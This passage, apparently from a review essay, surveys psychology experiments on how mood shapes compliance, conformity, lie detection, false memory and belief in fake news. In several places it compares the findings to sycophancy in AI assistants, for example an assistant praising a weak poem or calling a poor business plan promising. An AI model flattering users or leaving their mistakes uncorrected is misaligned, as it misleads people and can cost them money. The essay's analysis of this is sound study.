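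Forgas (1998) tested whether the wording of a request changes how mood affects agreement. He left envelopes on desks in a university library, some containing funny cartoons and others pictures of car accidents. After library users had looked inside, someone asked them for paper, either politely or with a blunt "Give me". People who had seen the cartoons were much more likely to agree to the rude request than those who had seen the accidents, and they judged it less impolite. Mood made little difference when the request was polite. A second experiment, which used stories instead of pictures, found the same pattern, and people remembered the wording of rude requests better than that of polite ones.

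Forgas concludes that people respond to an ordinary request almost automatically, so their mood has little effect. A rude request makes them think about the person asking, and their mood then influences their judgement. If he is right, a polite swindler gains little from a victim's good mood. His explanation is nearly the reverse of the one for the fee experiments, where a good mood was supposed to matter because people thought too little. Petty and Briñol's scheme allows for both explanations, but having both makes it hard to predict when a cheerful person will comply.

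Forgas found that people in a good mood were more cooperative in negotiations and more willing to make deals, while those in a bad mood competed more. He treats the cooperation as a sign of trust. Such trust need not be a mistake, because negotiators who cooperate can both end up better off, and refusing a deal can do as much harm as accepting a bad one.

### Going along with a wrong answer

Conformity is closer to gullibility, because a person who adopts a group's wrong answer makes an error. In *Conformity*, Tong, Tan and colleagues (2008) put people in a positive, neutral or negative mood and asked them six mathematical questions. On three of these, people saw the same wrong answer from five bogus participants. They gave their own answers in private, which reduced the pressure to fit in. As the researchers had predicted, people conformed more in a good mood and less in a bad one.

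Of the mood experiments on agreement, this one is most like a test of sycophancy in a language model. It measured conformity only on questions where the group was wrong, even though five people who agree about a sum are usually right. It therefore can't show whether the happy participants had become worse at telling good answers from bad or just readier to follow others. A sycophancy test in which every user is mistaken has the same weakness.

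Other results do not fit a simple link between good mood and conformity. John Darley (1966) found that people conformed more when they were afraid of receiving electric shocks. Four experiments comparing Westerners and East Asians found that people in a good mood departed from the norms of their own culture. Westerners valued self-expression less and preferred objects that reflected conformity, while East Asians moved in the opposite direction. If that finding is sound, the effect of a good mood on conformity may depend on whether a person's culture expects people to conform.

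### The emotional seesaw

The largest effects on compliance come from a sudden change of feeling. The Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Ryszard Nawrat call this the emotional seesaw, and they took the idea from police interrogations in which a kind officer replaces a brutal one. In a 1998 experiment, they put papers that looked like parking fines under the wipers of illegally parked cars. The papers were actually advertisements for a hair tonic or appeals for blood donors. After drivers had picked one up and read it, a student asked them to fill in a questionnaire about traffic. Of the drivers who had briefly feared a fine, 56% agreed after the advertisement and 68% after the appeal. When the same papers were taped to the car door, where Polish police never leave fines, 34% and 40% agreed, respectively. Of the drivers who found no paper, 36% agreed. Each group had 50 drivers.

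In another experiment, pedestrians crossing a street illegally heard what sounded like a police whistle, then turned round and saw no policeman. Someone asked them for money. The request came with no reason, with an empty reason ("because we have to collect as much money as possible"), or with a real one, a holiday camp for mentally handicapped children. These are the percentages who gave without asking any questions:

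| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| No whistle | 11% | 15% | 59% |

People who had not heard the whistle were 44 points more likely to give for the real reason than for the empty one, but those who had heard it were no more likely to give for the real reason. People who had heard it were also more generous whatever the reason, so relief both lowered their standards and made them less able, or less inclined, to tell a good reason from a bad one. They still wanted some reason, since far fewer gave when there was none.

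Dolinski and Nawrat measured positive feelings and concluded that good mood did not explain why relief makes people more compliant. In a later experiment, a caller claiming to be from the telephone company told some people that they had overpaid and would get a large refund, and others that they owed money. She then made the senseless request that they move the receiver to the other ear to test a new system. Few people in either group obeyed. Many more did when the caller told them, before making the request, that the refund or debt belonged to another customer with the same surname.

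*Mindlessly Polite* (2017) describes an attempt to produce the same effect under better control. Visitors to a German university library took a quiz with five questions that were either easy or hard. Half of them then learned that they would get 50 cents for each wrong answer and nothing for each correct one, which suddenly disappointed those who had done well and pleased those who had done badly. As they left, a student asked them to sign a petition for the right to choose their own transport to university, a right they already had. Among the 79 visitors, those who had been through this reversal signed more often and later remembered fewer details of the petition and the woman who presented it. They also seemed to raise fewer objections, though that difference was significant only on a one-sided test. A second experiment, designed to repeat the first with 41 students, showed the same pattern.

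People who ended up pleased were no more or less compliant than people who ended up disappointed. The researchers attribute the effect to mindlessness, because the plan of action that goes with the first emotion has stopped and no new plan has replaced it yet. A simpler explanation is distraction. Someone who has just learned that a quiz pays for wrong answers may still be puzzling over that and sign a petition without listening. Under either explanation, people are open to a silly request because they have been interrupted, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly.

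### Who flatters, and who believes it

All these experiments change the mood of the person who receives a request. *Mood effects on ingratiation* (Matovic and Forgas, 2018) examines the mood of the speaker instead. In its first experiment, people in a mildly bad mood tried harder to make somebody like them, using tactics such as flattery, agreeing with the other person's opinions and promoting themselves. One would expect the opposite if a good mood made speakers more agreeable and more reluctant to say unwelcome things. In the second experiment, messages written in a bad mood left readers with a more favourable impression of the writer.

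The explanation is that flattery takes skill, because a compliment has to suit its recipient and sound sincere. People in a bad mood took longer over their messages and appeared to think harder about them. This fits the earlier finding that sad people write more persuasive arguments. It also means that careful thinking does not always make people more truthful, since someone who wants another person's favour can use it to flatter them.

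The third experiment looked at recipients, and there too a bad mood made people more willing to accept ingratiation, provided that it was realistic. This fits poorly with the view that sadness makes people suspicious of everything. It fits better with the fee experiments, where strong arguments persuaded the students in the worse mood more than the others. People in a bad mood may respond to a believable compliment much as they do to a strong argument. But a believable compliment can still be false, so a test of gullibility would have to compare deserved praise with undeserved praise.

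Flattery often benefits the flatterer, and the person flattered may find it hard to see the harm it does them. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, studied leaders who reward flatterers and argue that they risk looking naive to onlookers. Onlookers therefore provide some check on flattery, because a manager who promotes his admirers risks his reputation. When a chatbot praises someone's weak poem, that person usually reads the praise alone, so nobody else is there to question it.

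### Lies meant to help

Flatterers want something for themselves, whereas a white lie is told for the listener's benefit, such as telling a nervous host that the burnt fish was delicious. Economists study white lies with games in which the benefit is money, so they can measure exactly who gains and how much.

In *White Lies* (2012), Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy had one participant learn the result of a die roll and report it to another, who then chose a number. The payments depended on whether the second player chose the number actually rolled, but only the first player knew the amounts. In some versions, a lie would leave both players richer if believed. In others, it would cost the liar a little and give the other player much more. Many participants refused to lie even when both players stood to gain, presumably because they disliked lying itself. But a fair number lied at their own expense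 to help a stranger they would never meet, which is hard to explain by self-interest.

Emma Levine and Maurice Schweitzer studied how people judge lies that help someone else. In *Are Liars Ethical?* (2014), they found that people considered a player whose lie helped another player more moral than one whose honesty helped himself. In *Prosocial Lies* (2015), they found that such lies could increase trust in the liar's good intentions, though they reduced trust in the liar's honesty.

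The raters whose choices shape an assistant may reward kindness, as Levine and Schweitzer's participants did, and prefer a reassuring falsehood to an unwelcome truth. But in the games, everyone judging the lie could see that it had made the listener richer. An assistant that calls a poor business plan promising pleases its user briefly and may lead them to lose a lot of money. Raters might judge that answer differently if they knew what happened to the business.

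### Agreeable people and obedience

An assistant trained to be warm is warm in every conversation, so a lasting trait may be a better comparison than a passing mood. Agreeableness is one of the five broad traits that personality psychologists most often measure. Agreeable people tend to be kind, cooperative and keen to avoid conflict.

The most troubling evidence about agreeable people comes from a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which a scientist told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know that, and many continued to the end. A French team later repeated the procedure as a fake television game show. Eight months afterwards, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (*Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, 2015) telephoned 35 men and 31 women who had taken part. They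 presented the call as an unrelated opinion poll and included a short personality questionnaire. People who scored higher on agreeableness, or on conscientiousness (being orderly and dutiful), had been willing to give stronger shocks. Political views and a history of activism were also related to how far people went.

Jarrett (2014) notes in *Friendly, conscientious people are more prone to "destructive obedience"* that psychologists usually take Milgram's results as proof of how powerful a situation can be, so it is notable that personality made a difference at all. It is also surprising at first that the kinder people on the show did more harm, but they had to choose between making one person suffer and openly defying whoever was running the game. An agreeable person who dislikes confrontation may find defiance harder to bear, particularly if the sufferer is out of sight.

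The study covered 66 people, which is few for a correlation between personality and behaviour, and the researchers measured personality only after the event. Taking part may have changed how people described themselves. Those who had obeyed, for instance, may have preferred to think of their conduct as cooperative. The result also concerns orders from an authority, and chatbot users are more often customers than authority figures. Still, it shows how a disposition most people consider a virtue can go together with doing the wrong thing when asked.

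### The nearest human parallel to a warm assistant

The white lie is the closest human counterpart to an assistant that avoids contradicting its user. It concerns the speaker, who knows the right answer but gives another one. The test for sycophancy checks whether a model does the same.

The parallel is imperfect. A white liar intends to help, but the model tests don't depend on intention. The games also involve money, while a warm assistant spares its user's feelings, and someone who wouldn't lie to make a stranger ten dollars richer might readily lie about a haircut. Erat and Gneezy also didn't make anyone warmer, so their results show that people tell kind lies, but not that friendliness makes them tell more. An experiment closer to the work on models would ask some people to be as warm as possible and others to be neutral, have both groups answer strangers' questions, some containing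 mistakes, and count how many mistakes each group left uncorrected.

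## Detecting lies, nonsense and false memories in a good or bad mood

Most of the experiments on persuasion and requests could measure what people in different moods accepted, but not how often they were wrong. Other researchers measured errors more directly by asking people to judge denials of a theft, meaningless sentences, obscure claims and their own memories.

### Denials of a theft

Joseph Forgas and Rebekah East (2008) showed participants a film that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then showed them video clips of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were telling the truth. The researchers had promised the speakers free cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Participants judged whether each speaker was guilty and how truthful they seemed. Forgas reports that participants in a bad mood detected guilt at a rate above chance, while those in a good or neutral mood did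 not.

"Above chance" is harder to interpret than it sounds, because listeners usually lean towards believing people. Park and Daibo (2014), in *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, cite an earlier study in which listeners were right about 67% of true statements but only 44% of lies. Those listeners said "lie" to 44% of the lies and 33% of the truths, which gives:

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.33) = −0.15 + 0.44 = 0.29

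So the listeners could tell lies from truths a little, although they missed more than half of the lies. If they grew more suspicious until they no longer favored either answer, they would catch 56% of the lies and wrongly doubt 44% of the truths. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) would not change, and their overall accuracy would stay at about 56%. A bad mood could therefore lift people above chance at spotting guilt just by making them more suspicious.

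Forgas (2014) reports in *Can Sadness Be Good for You?* that participants in a bad mood gave more guilty verdicts overall, but were also better at distinguishing liars from honest speakers. Forgas and East's signal detection analysis shows that suspicion alone did not explain the results. The extra guilty verdicts don't necessarily mean that honest speakers fared worse, since catching more liars also increases the number of guilty verdicts.

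The lie-detection result in Forgas and East's *On being happy and gullible* is mainly about sadness, despite the title. Happy and neutral participants both performed at chance. Since the neutral group could hardly have done worse, the experiment had little room to show that a good mood makes people worse at detecting lies.

In related experiments, Forgas and East asked people whether facial expressions were genuine. Participants in a bad mood judged fewer of them genuine, whether the expressions were pleasant or unpleasant, and those in a good mood were more confident in their judgements. Actors had posed the expressions, so rejecting them was in a sense correct. But the experiments included no spontaneous expressions for comparison, so they show only that people in a bad mood were more suspicious.

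### What sad and happy judges notice

A large review by DePaulo and colleagues, which Park and Daibo describe, found no good evidence that liars look away and fidget, though most people think they do. But lies tend to be vaguer, less logical and less detailed than true accounts. Listeners should therefore detect lies better by attending to the story than by watching the speaker's hands.

Reinhard and Schwarz (2012), in *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, tested whether mood affects which cues a listener uses. In their first two experiments, people in a bad mood classified both true and false messages more accurately than people in a good mood. Extra suspicion alone would have made them more accurate on lies but less accurate on truths, so the improvement on both is good evidence that they were better at telling the two apart.

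In the third experiment, the researchers independently varied the speaker's movements (fidgety or calm) and the plausibility of the message (high or low). Sad participants believed the plausible messages more than the implausible ones and ignored the fidgeting. Happy participants were influenced by the movements but not by the plausibility. This resembles the fee experiments, but it is also a clear case of happy people relying on a simple cue, which persuasion research mostly lacks.

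Plausibility is a better guide than fidgeting, but it can still mislead. A sad listener might believe a practised liar with a plausible story, or doubt an honest witness with an unlikely one. The third experiment shows what people relied on, but only the first two show that sad people were right more often.

Another experiment, with 208 people, used interviews instead of video clips. Some participants questioned a friend and others a stranger. Interviewers in a happy mood were less likely to detect deception than those in a sad mood. Interviewers did no better with friends than with strangers. The experiment had no neutral group, so a happy mood could have impaired detection or a sad mood could have improved it.

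### Angry judges

In most of these experiments the bad mood is sadness. But detectives may feel angry with a suspect as well as sad for the victim, and anger seems to work differently. In a 1994 experiment by Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer, angry people were more likely to find someone guilty if the person fitted a stereotype about who commits such offences, while the stereotype did not affect sad people's judgments.

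Park and Daibo tested whether angry people are also worse at detecting lies. Students in Japan spent ten minutes writing about a recent event that made them very angry or very sad, or about what they had done that morning. The researchers left out three who wrote about being deceived, since the memory might have made them suspicious. The other 47 watched four interviews of about a minute each, in which a student described what people did in a film that took place in a convenience store. Two of the speakers told the truth, and the other two lied to cover up thefts by people they were supposed to treat as friends.

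| Mood | Students | Correct judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 15 | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| Neutral | 16 | 30 of 64 | 47% |
| Sad | 16 | 42 of 64 | 66% |

Mood significantly affected accuracy (F(2, 44) = 5.75, p < .01), by about the same amount for truths and lies. Sad students did significantly better than angry ones, and their advantage over neutral students was borderline significant. Angry students did not do significantly worse than neutral ones, so the study is stronger evidence that anger lacks the benefit of sadness than that anger reduces accuracy. Angry students reported relying more on the speaker's behaviour, and sad students more on what the speaker said. This difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in accuracy.

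The study used only four clips, and the truthful speakers described a theft while the liars described a visit without one. A student who found thefts easy to believe would have judged all four clips correctly. Park and Daibo acknowledge this problem and suggest varying the story's content independently of its truth.

A later paper in Korean, *판단자의 부정적 감정과 거짓말 판단과의 관계에서 확실성의 매개효과 검증* (Park, 2015), proposes that the important difference between anger and sadness is certainty. Angry people feel sure of themselves, so they see no need to examine a statement closely, whereas sad people doubt their own judgement and look again. On a scale from 1 to 6, angry students rated their certainty at 3.7 and sad students at 2.9. When the analysis controlled for certainty, mood no longer had a significant effect on accuracy.

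The paper reports accuracy of 36% for angry students, 47% for neutral ones and 68% for sad ones. This result probably isn't independent of the earlier one. The paper used the same clips, and its neutral group has the same size, the same number of men and women and the same scores as before. Adding one angry student who got every clip wrong and one sad student who got every clip right to the earlier data would produce exactly the other two figures. According to the paper, it reworks part of a doctoral thesis and adds an experiment. The data on certainty are new, but the two accuracy results should probably be counted as one.

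A mood may affect judgment through how certain it makes people feel, not how pleasant it is. Park uses an older classification of emotions that groups happiness and contentment with anger as certain feelings, and hope with sadness and worry as uncertain ones. If certainty is what matters, hopeful people should judge carefully even though hope is pleasant. Park did not test this. The study measured how certain people felt without trying to change it, so examining the clips more closely could also have made people less certain.

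Anger does not always make people rely on existing beliefs. In a computer game that Forgas describes, participants had to shoot only at figures carrying a gun. Overall, they shot more readily at figures who looked Muslim, some of whom wore a turban. Happiness strengthened this bias and anger weakened it, which is hard to reconcile with the 1994 finding on stereotypes.

### Nonsense and obscure claims

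Forgas, Matovic and Slater (2024) tested gullibility with meaningless sentences, which people in a good, neutral or bad mood rated for how meaningful, trustworthy and profound they were. Some came from a spoof website that shuffles the vocabulary of the New Age author Deepak Chopra into sentences such as "Good health imparts reality to subtle creativity". Others were random combinations of psychological jargon.

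Happy participants saw more meaning in both kinds of sentence than neutral or sad participants. Everyone found the New Age sentences more meaningful than the jargon. Happy participants also answered faster and later remembered less of the text. Unlike the lie-detection experiment, this one found a difference between a good mood and a neutral one.

Participants who were fooled more also tended to be more confident, but the correlation was weak (r(79) = .23, p = .036), with confidence accounting for about 5% of the variation. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the sample was about 81 people, or roughly 27 per mood if the groups were equal. If the result holds, people cannot rely on feeling doubt when a good mood has made them careless.

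Forgas also reports that d′ was lower in the good mood than in the bad one, meaning that happy participants were worse at telling correct from misleading information. This is puzzling, because calculating d′ requires two kinds of item, and his chapter describes only meaningless sentences. The figure may come from the memory test, in which participants could have confused sentences they had read with new ones. The ratings, like ratings of random patterns, measure only how readily people find meaning.

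The same applies to Forgas and Matovic's studies of abstract paintings, including one by Jackson Pollock, because seeing meaning in such a painting is not obviously a mistake. Happy people saw more meaning in the paintings than sad people did, both in a study of 170 people in public places and in a laboratory study of 55.

Forgas and East asked people to rate urban legends and rumours, such as the claims that power lines cause leukaemia and that the CIA killed President Kennedy. A bad mood made people more sceptical, but only of claims new to them. Forgas suggests that people had already made up their minds about the familiar claims and just remembered their earlier judgement. If so, a good mood would do little to change someone's view of a well-known conspiracy theory.

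A better-designed test used 25 true and 25 false trivia statements. Participants rated each one and then learned whether it was true. Two weeks later, the researchers put them in a good or bad mood and asked them to judge the statements again. Only those in a bad mood could tell the true statements from the false ones. Those in a good mood tended to call every statement they had seen before true, as though they remembered the statements but not which were false. Because the researchers changed people's moods two weeks after the learning, mood must have affected how people used their memories rather than how well they had learned. The result suggests that a cheerful person may believe a rumour because she recognises it from an article debunking it.

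Koch and Forgas (2012) looked at another misleading cue, how easy a claim is to read. People tend to judge a statement as truer when it is in clear print. Participants watched a happy, neutral or sad film and then judged 30 obscure statements, such as "Instead of iron, horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood". Half of the statements were true. Some stood out clearly against the background, and others were faint. Happy and neutral participants judged the clear statements true more often than the faint ones.

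The sad participants did not do this. Forgas's 2014 chapter says that a bad mood eliminated the effect of clear print, while his later chapter says in one place that it reversed the effect and in another that it eliminated it. Elimination is the safer reading. It means that sad people avoided one source of error, but it doesn't show that they knew more about the subjects of the statements. Someone who ignored the print and tossed a coin would also have shown no effect of print, and would have been right only half the time.

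### Misleading questions and words nobody said

People can also be gullible about what they have seen. If a police officer asks a witness whether she noticed the stop sign, the witness may later remember one even though there was none. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *Mood effects on eyewitness memory* (Forgas, Laham and Vargas, 2005) reports three experiments on how mood changes this effect.

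In the first experiment, participants saw photographs of a car crash or a wedding. An hour later, they recalled a happy or sad event from their own lives and then answered questions about the photographs. Some questions mentioned false details, such as a stop sign instead of a yield sign. After another 45 minutes, the researchers tested the participants' memory. Happy participants remembered more of the false details as real, while sad participants remembered almost none.

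In the second, more realistic experiment, a woman burst into a lecture and argued with the lecturer for five minutes. The students did not know that the researchers had staged it. A week later, after a film had changed the students' mood, some of them answered questions that mentioned a brown jacket, although the woman's jacket had been black. Again, sad witnesses were less likely to remember the false details. In both experiments, a signal detection analysis found that sad witnesses were better at telling real details from planted ones, which they could not have achieved by saying no to everything.

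In the third experiment, participants watched videos of a robbery and a wedding, and the researchers told some of them to control their mood, but the misleading questions still reduced the accuracy of happy participants and not that of sad ones. Participants were unaware that mood had affected them. In the persuasion experiment that relied on the weather, by contrast, pointing out the source of the mood removed its effect. Perhaps people can discount a mood once they know what caused it but can't simply decide not to be influenced by it.

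Other researchers' evidence is less favourable to this conclusion. Greenstein and Franklin (2020) found that anger increases susceptibility to misinformation. They also cite studies in which negative emotions led to stronger misinformation effects than positive ones, though not consistently. High arousal typically makes people more vulnerable too. Witnesses to a real robbery are more likely to be frightened or angry than mildly sad, so Forgas and colleagues' findings may not apply to them.

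People can form false memories without being asked a misleading question. In a standard task, participants learn a list of related words such as *nurse*, *sick* and *medicine*, and many later remember the word *doctor*, which was not on the list. In *With Sadness Comes Accuracy; With Happiness, False Memory*, Storbeck and Clore (2005) used music to put participants in a good or bad mood before they learned such lists. Sad participants falsely remembered fewer words than a control group whose mood the researchers had not tried to change. They remembered about as many of the words that were on the lists, so they weren't just more reluctant to report words.

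People can learn a list by thinking about what the words have in common, which brings *doctor* to mind, or by attending to each word separately. Storbeck and Clore's explanation is that a good mood encourages the first and a bad mood the second. If so, the mood must be present during learning to affect the illusion. Storbeck and Clore (2011) describe earlier evidence that warning people about the illusion reduces it only if the warning comes before the list. *Mood Congruent False Memories Persist Over Time* reports that they found the same for sadness, which reduced the illusion only if it came before the list.

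Storbeck (2013) notes that people who focus on each word attend less to how the words are connected. This hardly matters for a list of words, but someone reading a long contract needs to understand how its clauses work together, and missing that may do more harm than misremembering one clause.

Researchers also disagree about whether these effects come from valence or arousal. A 2024 review, *Contradictory findings in the study of emotional false memory*, describes later experiments by Storbeck that used pictures and controlled for arousal, and still found that unpleasant feelings reduced false memories. *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval* reports the opposite, from a study that used everyday events instead of word lists and changed people's mood just before the memory test. Both findings could hold if valence matters during learning and arousal matters during remembering.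 That would not explain the trivia experiment, in which a mood that began two weeks after the learning made a large difference.

### Existing knowledge and new detail

Forgas attributes his results to two effects of mood, which correspond roughly to response bias and discrimination. First, a mood brings matching thoughts to mind, so happy people think more easily of reasons to trust someone, and sad people think more easily of reasons not to.

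The second effect is on how people take in information. In *Don't Worry, Be Sad!* (2013), Forgas adopts a theory by Herbert Bless and Klaus Fiedler, who borrowed its terms from the child psychologist Jean Piaget. A good mood favours assimilation, in which people fit new information into what they already know. A bad mood favours accommodation, in which they attend to new details and adjust their ideas to fit them. In this theory, as in feelings-as-information theory, a mood signals whether the situation is safe, but a good mood is supposed to change how people think, not just how much.

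Several experiments support both halves of this account. In one, researchers put small toys and trinkets near the till of a suburban shop and asked customers afterwards what they had seen. Customers remembered more on cold, rainy days with sad music playing than on sunny days with cheerful music, although they had spent similar amounts of time in the shop. In another, people read a philosophical essay with a photograph of its supposed author. Happy readers rated the essay more highly when the photograph showed an older man in tweed than when it showed a casually dressed young woman. The photograph had little effect on sad readers, who presumably judged the essay more on its content.

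The evidence doesn't clearly show whether mood changes how people think or just how hard they try. Sad participants took longer over many of these tasks, as they would if they were trying harder. In another of Forgas's experiments, people could work on difficult questions for as long as they liked, and the sad ones kept going longer and got more right.

A better test would be a task in which existing knowledge leads to the correct answer, because happy people should then do at least as well as sad ones. In most of the experiments above, the researchers made familiar ideas and convenient cues misleading. The word *doctor* was missing from a list where it plainly belonged, and how clearly a claim was printed had nothing to do with whether it was true. Outside the laboratory, claims that people have heard many times are probably true more often than claims they have never heard, and a witness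 who assumes that a police officer's question is accurate will usually be right. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how many mistakes a good mood causes in ordinary life.

The findings also come largely from Forgas's laboratory. He describes his review as covering "extensive evidence from our laboratory", and he co-authored the studies of theft denials, facial expressions, rumours, trivia, print, nonsense, paintings and misleading questions. Reinhard and Schwarz and the interview study independently support the claim that sad people detect lies better than happy ones, and the word-list experiments come from a separate group. None of the independent studies covered here supports the findings on nonsense and clear print, and other researchers' work on misinformation partly contradicts Forgas's. Some of the samples are small, which makes independent replication more important.

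Other researchers have also questioned whether each mood has a fixed style of thinking. Levine and Bluck describe work in which happy people said they recognised details typical of a familiar situation whether or not they had seen them, while sad people were more cautious and more accurate. This fits the idea of assimilation well. But Park and Daibo point out that a detective could be an exception if, as one theory holds, good moods encourage whatever style of thinking is already in use. She is already working through the evidence methodically, so sadness might make her less careful and a good mood might help.

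Relying on existing beliefs doesn't always make people trusting, either. A news release from Ohio State University describes five experiments by Robert Lount (2010) in which students in a good or neutral mood had to decide whether to trust a stranger. Happy students found a stranger with trustworthy-looking features more trustworthy than neutral students did. But a good mood could make students less trusting when they had some reason to be suspicious. Lount gives the example of a professional who buys a new client a nice lunch, which may make things worse if the client already has doubts about him.

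## Fake news and attempts to repeat the mood experiments

Most of the experiments so far used material that researchers had written, filmed or staged. Fake news offers a more realistic test, because the false headlines actually circulated and fact-checkers have shown them to be false. Studies of fake news also tend to have hundreds or thousands of participants, while many of the older mood experiments had about ten per group.

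### Feelings and belief in false headlines

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people online how strongly they felt each of 20 emotions "at this moment". The participants then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, shown as Facebook posts, on a scale from 1 to 4. Half of the headlines were true and half were invented.

People with stronger feelings believed the fake headlines more, whether the feelings were pleasant or unpleasant. The estimated rating of fake headlines rose from 1.34 for people with the least positive feeling to 1.96 for those with the most, and from 1.50 to 2.45 for negative feeling. Belief in the true headlines hardly changed, so people with stronger feelings were also worse at telling true from false. The only four of the 20 feelings with no clear link to poorer discernment were interested, alert, determined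 and attentive, which are closer to concentration than to emotion.

People with more unpleasant feelings believed more fake headlines, which is evidence against the general claim that feeling bad protects people from false claims. It is only weak evidence about mild sadness, the state that most of the mood experiments produced, because the questionnaire covered feelings such as fear, guilt, hostility and excitement, and did not include "sad", "happy" or "calm".

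Martel and colleagues also measured feelings without changing them. When researchers choose at random who watches a sad film, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a later difference probably comes from the film. People who arrive at a survey frightened and ashamed may differ from the rest in many other ways, such as how well they slept or how much they worry about politics. Careless answers could also produce the pattern, since someone who clicks at random will report fairly strong feelings and overrate the accuracy of fake headlines. Martel and colleagues reply that careless people would also have scored high on "interested" and "attentive", yet these feelings were not associated with poorer discernment. This is a fair answer on carelessness, but it doesn't address the other differences between people.

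The link may not hold in general. *Emotions in misinformation studies* (Lühring, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study in Austria with 422 people and 24 headlines about COVID-19. A colleague had already collected the data, but the researchers who wrote the predictions registered them before seeing any of it. The survey added six feelings, including "sad" and "happy", to the same questionnaire. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 0 to 100, giving false ones an average of 23 and true ones 67.

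None of the 26 feelings was associated with significantly poorer discernment, and one, "inspired", was associated with better discernment. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.5 points smaller for each extra point of sadness on a five-point scale and 2.3 points larger for each extra point of happiness. Both figures are contrary to the idea that sad people judge better, but neither was significant.

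Lühring and colleagues asked people how they had felt over the past few days rather than how they felt at that moment, and noticed the difference only after collecting the data. They argue that their result should still count for more than the earlier one, which was exploratory. But a feeling from a few days ago may have little influence on how someone judges a headline today, so the study is a weak test of the effects of passing moods. The sample was also well educated and mostly left of centre.

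### Telling people to rely on emotion or reason

Martel and colleagues went on to run four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They told some participants that emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to judge headlines by their feelings. They told others the same about reason, and in three of the experiments a control group received neither message. Their statistical model gives these average ratings, on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely true"):

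| Instruction | Fake headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

Asking people to rely on emotion raised their belief in fake headlines by 0.12 points over the control group (p = .003), or about 10% measured from the bottom of the scale. It had no significant effect on belief in true headlines. The evidence that it reduced discernment is weaker, because the overall test fell just short of significance (p = .069). Asking people to rely on reason made no difference, perhaps because the control group said they already relied on it a lot.

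The effect came from the three experiments on one recruitment platform. The fourth, with 1,175 people from another platform, found essentially no effect, and its participants followed the instructions less. The researchers also dropped their preregistered analysis plan after learning that its method could introduce bias, so none of the analyses they report were preregistered. The instruction was also blunt, and someone who has just read that feelings lead to good decisions may guess what the experimenter expects or stop treating the task as a question about accuracy.

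These experiments changed how much people relied on their feelings but did not try to change the feelings themselves. According to feelings-as-information theory, relying on feelings should make cheerful people believe more and gloomy people believe less. An experiment that combined the instruction with a happy or sad film would show whether relying on feelings does harm only when the feelings are pleasant.

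### Trying to keep emotion out of it

A headline can also provoke emotion itself. In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news but emotion regulation does not*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues showed 998 people 16 political headlines each. Participants picked emojis to show what they felt and said whether each headline described a real event. They reported at least one emotion for 69% of true headlines and 70% of fake ones, which does not fit the popular idea that fake news works by being more emotional.

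When people felt an emotion, their odds of believing a fake headline were about 4.2 times as high, and their odds of believing a true one were about 3.3 times as high. So emotion was linked mainly to believing headlines more readily, whether fake or true, and only secondarily to being worse at telling them apart. It is also unclear whether the emotion or the belief came first, because people may feel more about news they already believe.

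To test whether emotion was the cause, Bago and colleagues tried to reduce it. They asked some of 1,007 new participants to hide any feelings while reading, a technique known as suppression. Others tried to read in a detached way, and a control group just read. In the planned comparison, the two techniques together did not significantly improve discernment (p = .08). After looking at the graph, the researchers compared suppression alone with the control group. The ratio of the odds of believing true headlines to the odds of believing fake ones, a measure closely related to d′, was about 40% higher with suppression (p = .02).

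They warned that this comparison was unplanned and calculated that they would need about 3,000 people to test it properly, then did so twice. The ratio was about 5% lower with suppression in the first test, which had 3,001 people, and about 11% lower in the second, which had 3,032 people and newer headlines. Neither difference was significant. In the second test, the instruction appeared above every headline, and leaving out the 6% of participants who failed an attention check did not change the result.

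The original finding was therefore probably chance. It came from a much larger sample, with 331 people in the suppression group, than most of the mood experiments, several of which also depend on one comparison with a p-value just under .05. However, the repeats don't show that emotion is harmless, because Bago and colleagues did not check whether suppression made anyone feel less, and an instruction to hide feelings may mean little to someone alone at a computer. They also did not repeat the detached reading, which seems more likely to reduce the feeling itself.

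### Anger as a cause and as a result

Of the emotions that Bago and colleagues measured, only anger went with better discernment, and only for headlines that did not suit the reader's politics. Lühring and colleagues' data suggest that this is because many people get angry when they recognise a headline as false. Their participants wrote down their first thoughts about each item, and often used words such as "nonsense" and "fake" after false headlines. By contrast, people whom a false headline made more anxious were also more likely to believe it. Here too the judgement may cause the emotion, since a warning about a dangerous vaccine frightens only people who think it might be true.

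Anger from an unrelated source seems to do harm. Greenstein and Franklin showed students an eight-minute film clip about a date. The experimenter was then polite to half of them, but insulted and interrupted the rest, lost their documents and gave them pointless work. All the students then answered 40 questions about the clip, half of which mentioned a false detail in passing. Before a surprise memory test, the insulted students wrote about something that had made them angry, and the others wrote about a visit to a museum.

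Among the 72 students in the analysis, the angry ones more often remembered the false details as part of the film (p = .041). Mood explained about 6% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = .058). Anger did not make the students worse at saying where the true details came from, so they had not just become generally careless. The p-value is just below the usual threshold of .05, and the task tested memory of a film rather than judgment of news.

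Students who were more confident were also more accurate about the sources of the details if they were calm (r = .47), but less accurate if they were angry (r = −.46). If this holds up, an angry witness who says she is certain deserves less trust than an angry witness who hesitates.

"Bad mood" is too broad a category for claims about gullibility, given these results and Park and Daibo's finding that sad students detected lies better than angry ones. Sadness may make people less gullible, but anger from an unrelated cause probably does not.

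### Repeating the experiments on attention

One explanation for the advantage of sad people is that they attend to details while happy people attend to the whole. Researchers often test this with a large letter made of small ones, such as an H made of Fs. People who find a target letter faster when it is the large letter than when it is a small one are attending more to the whole.

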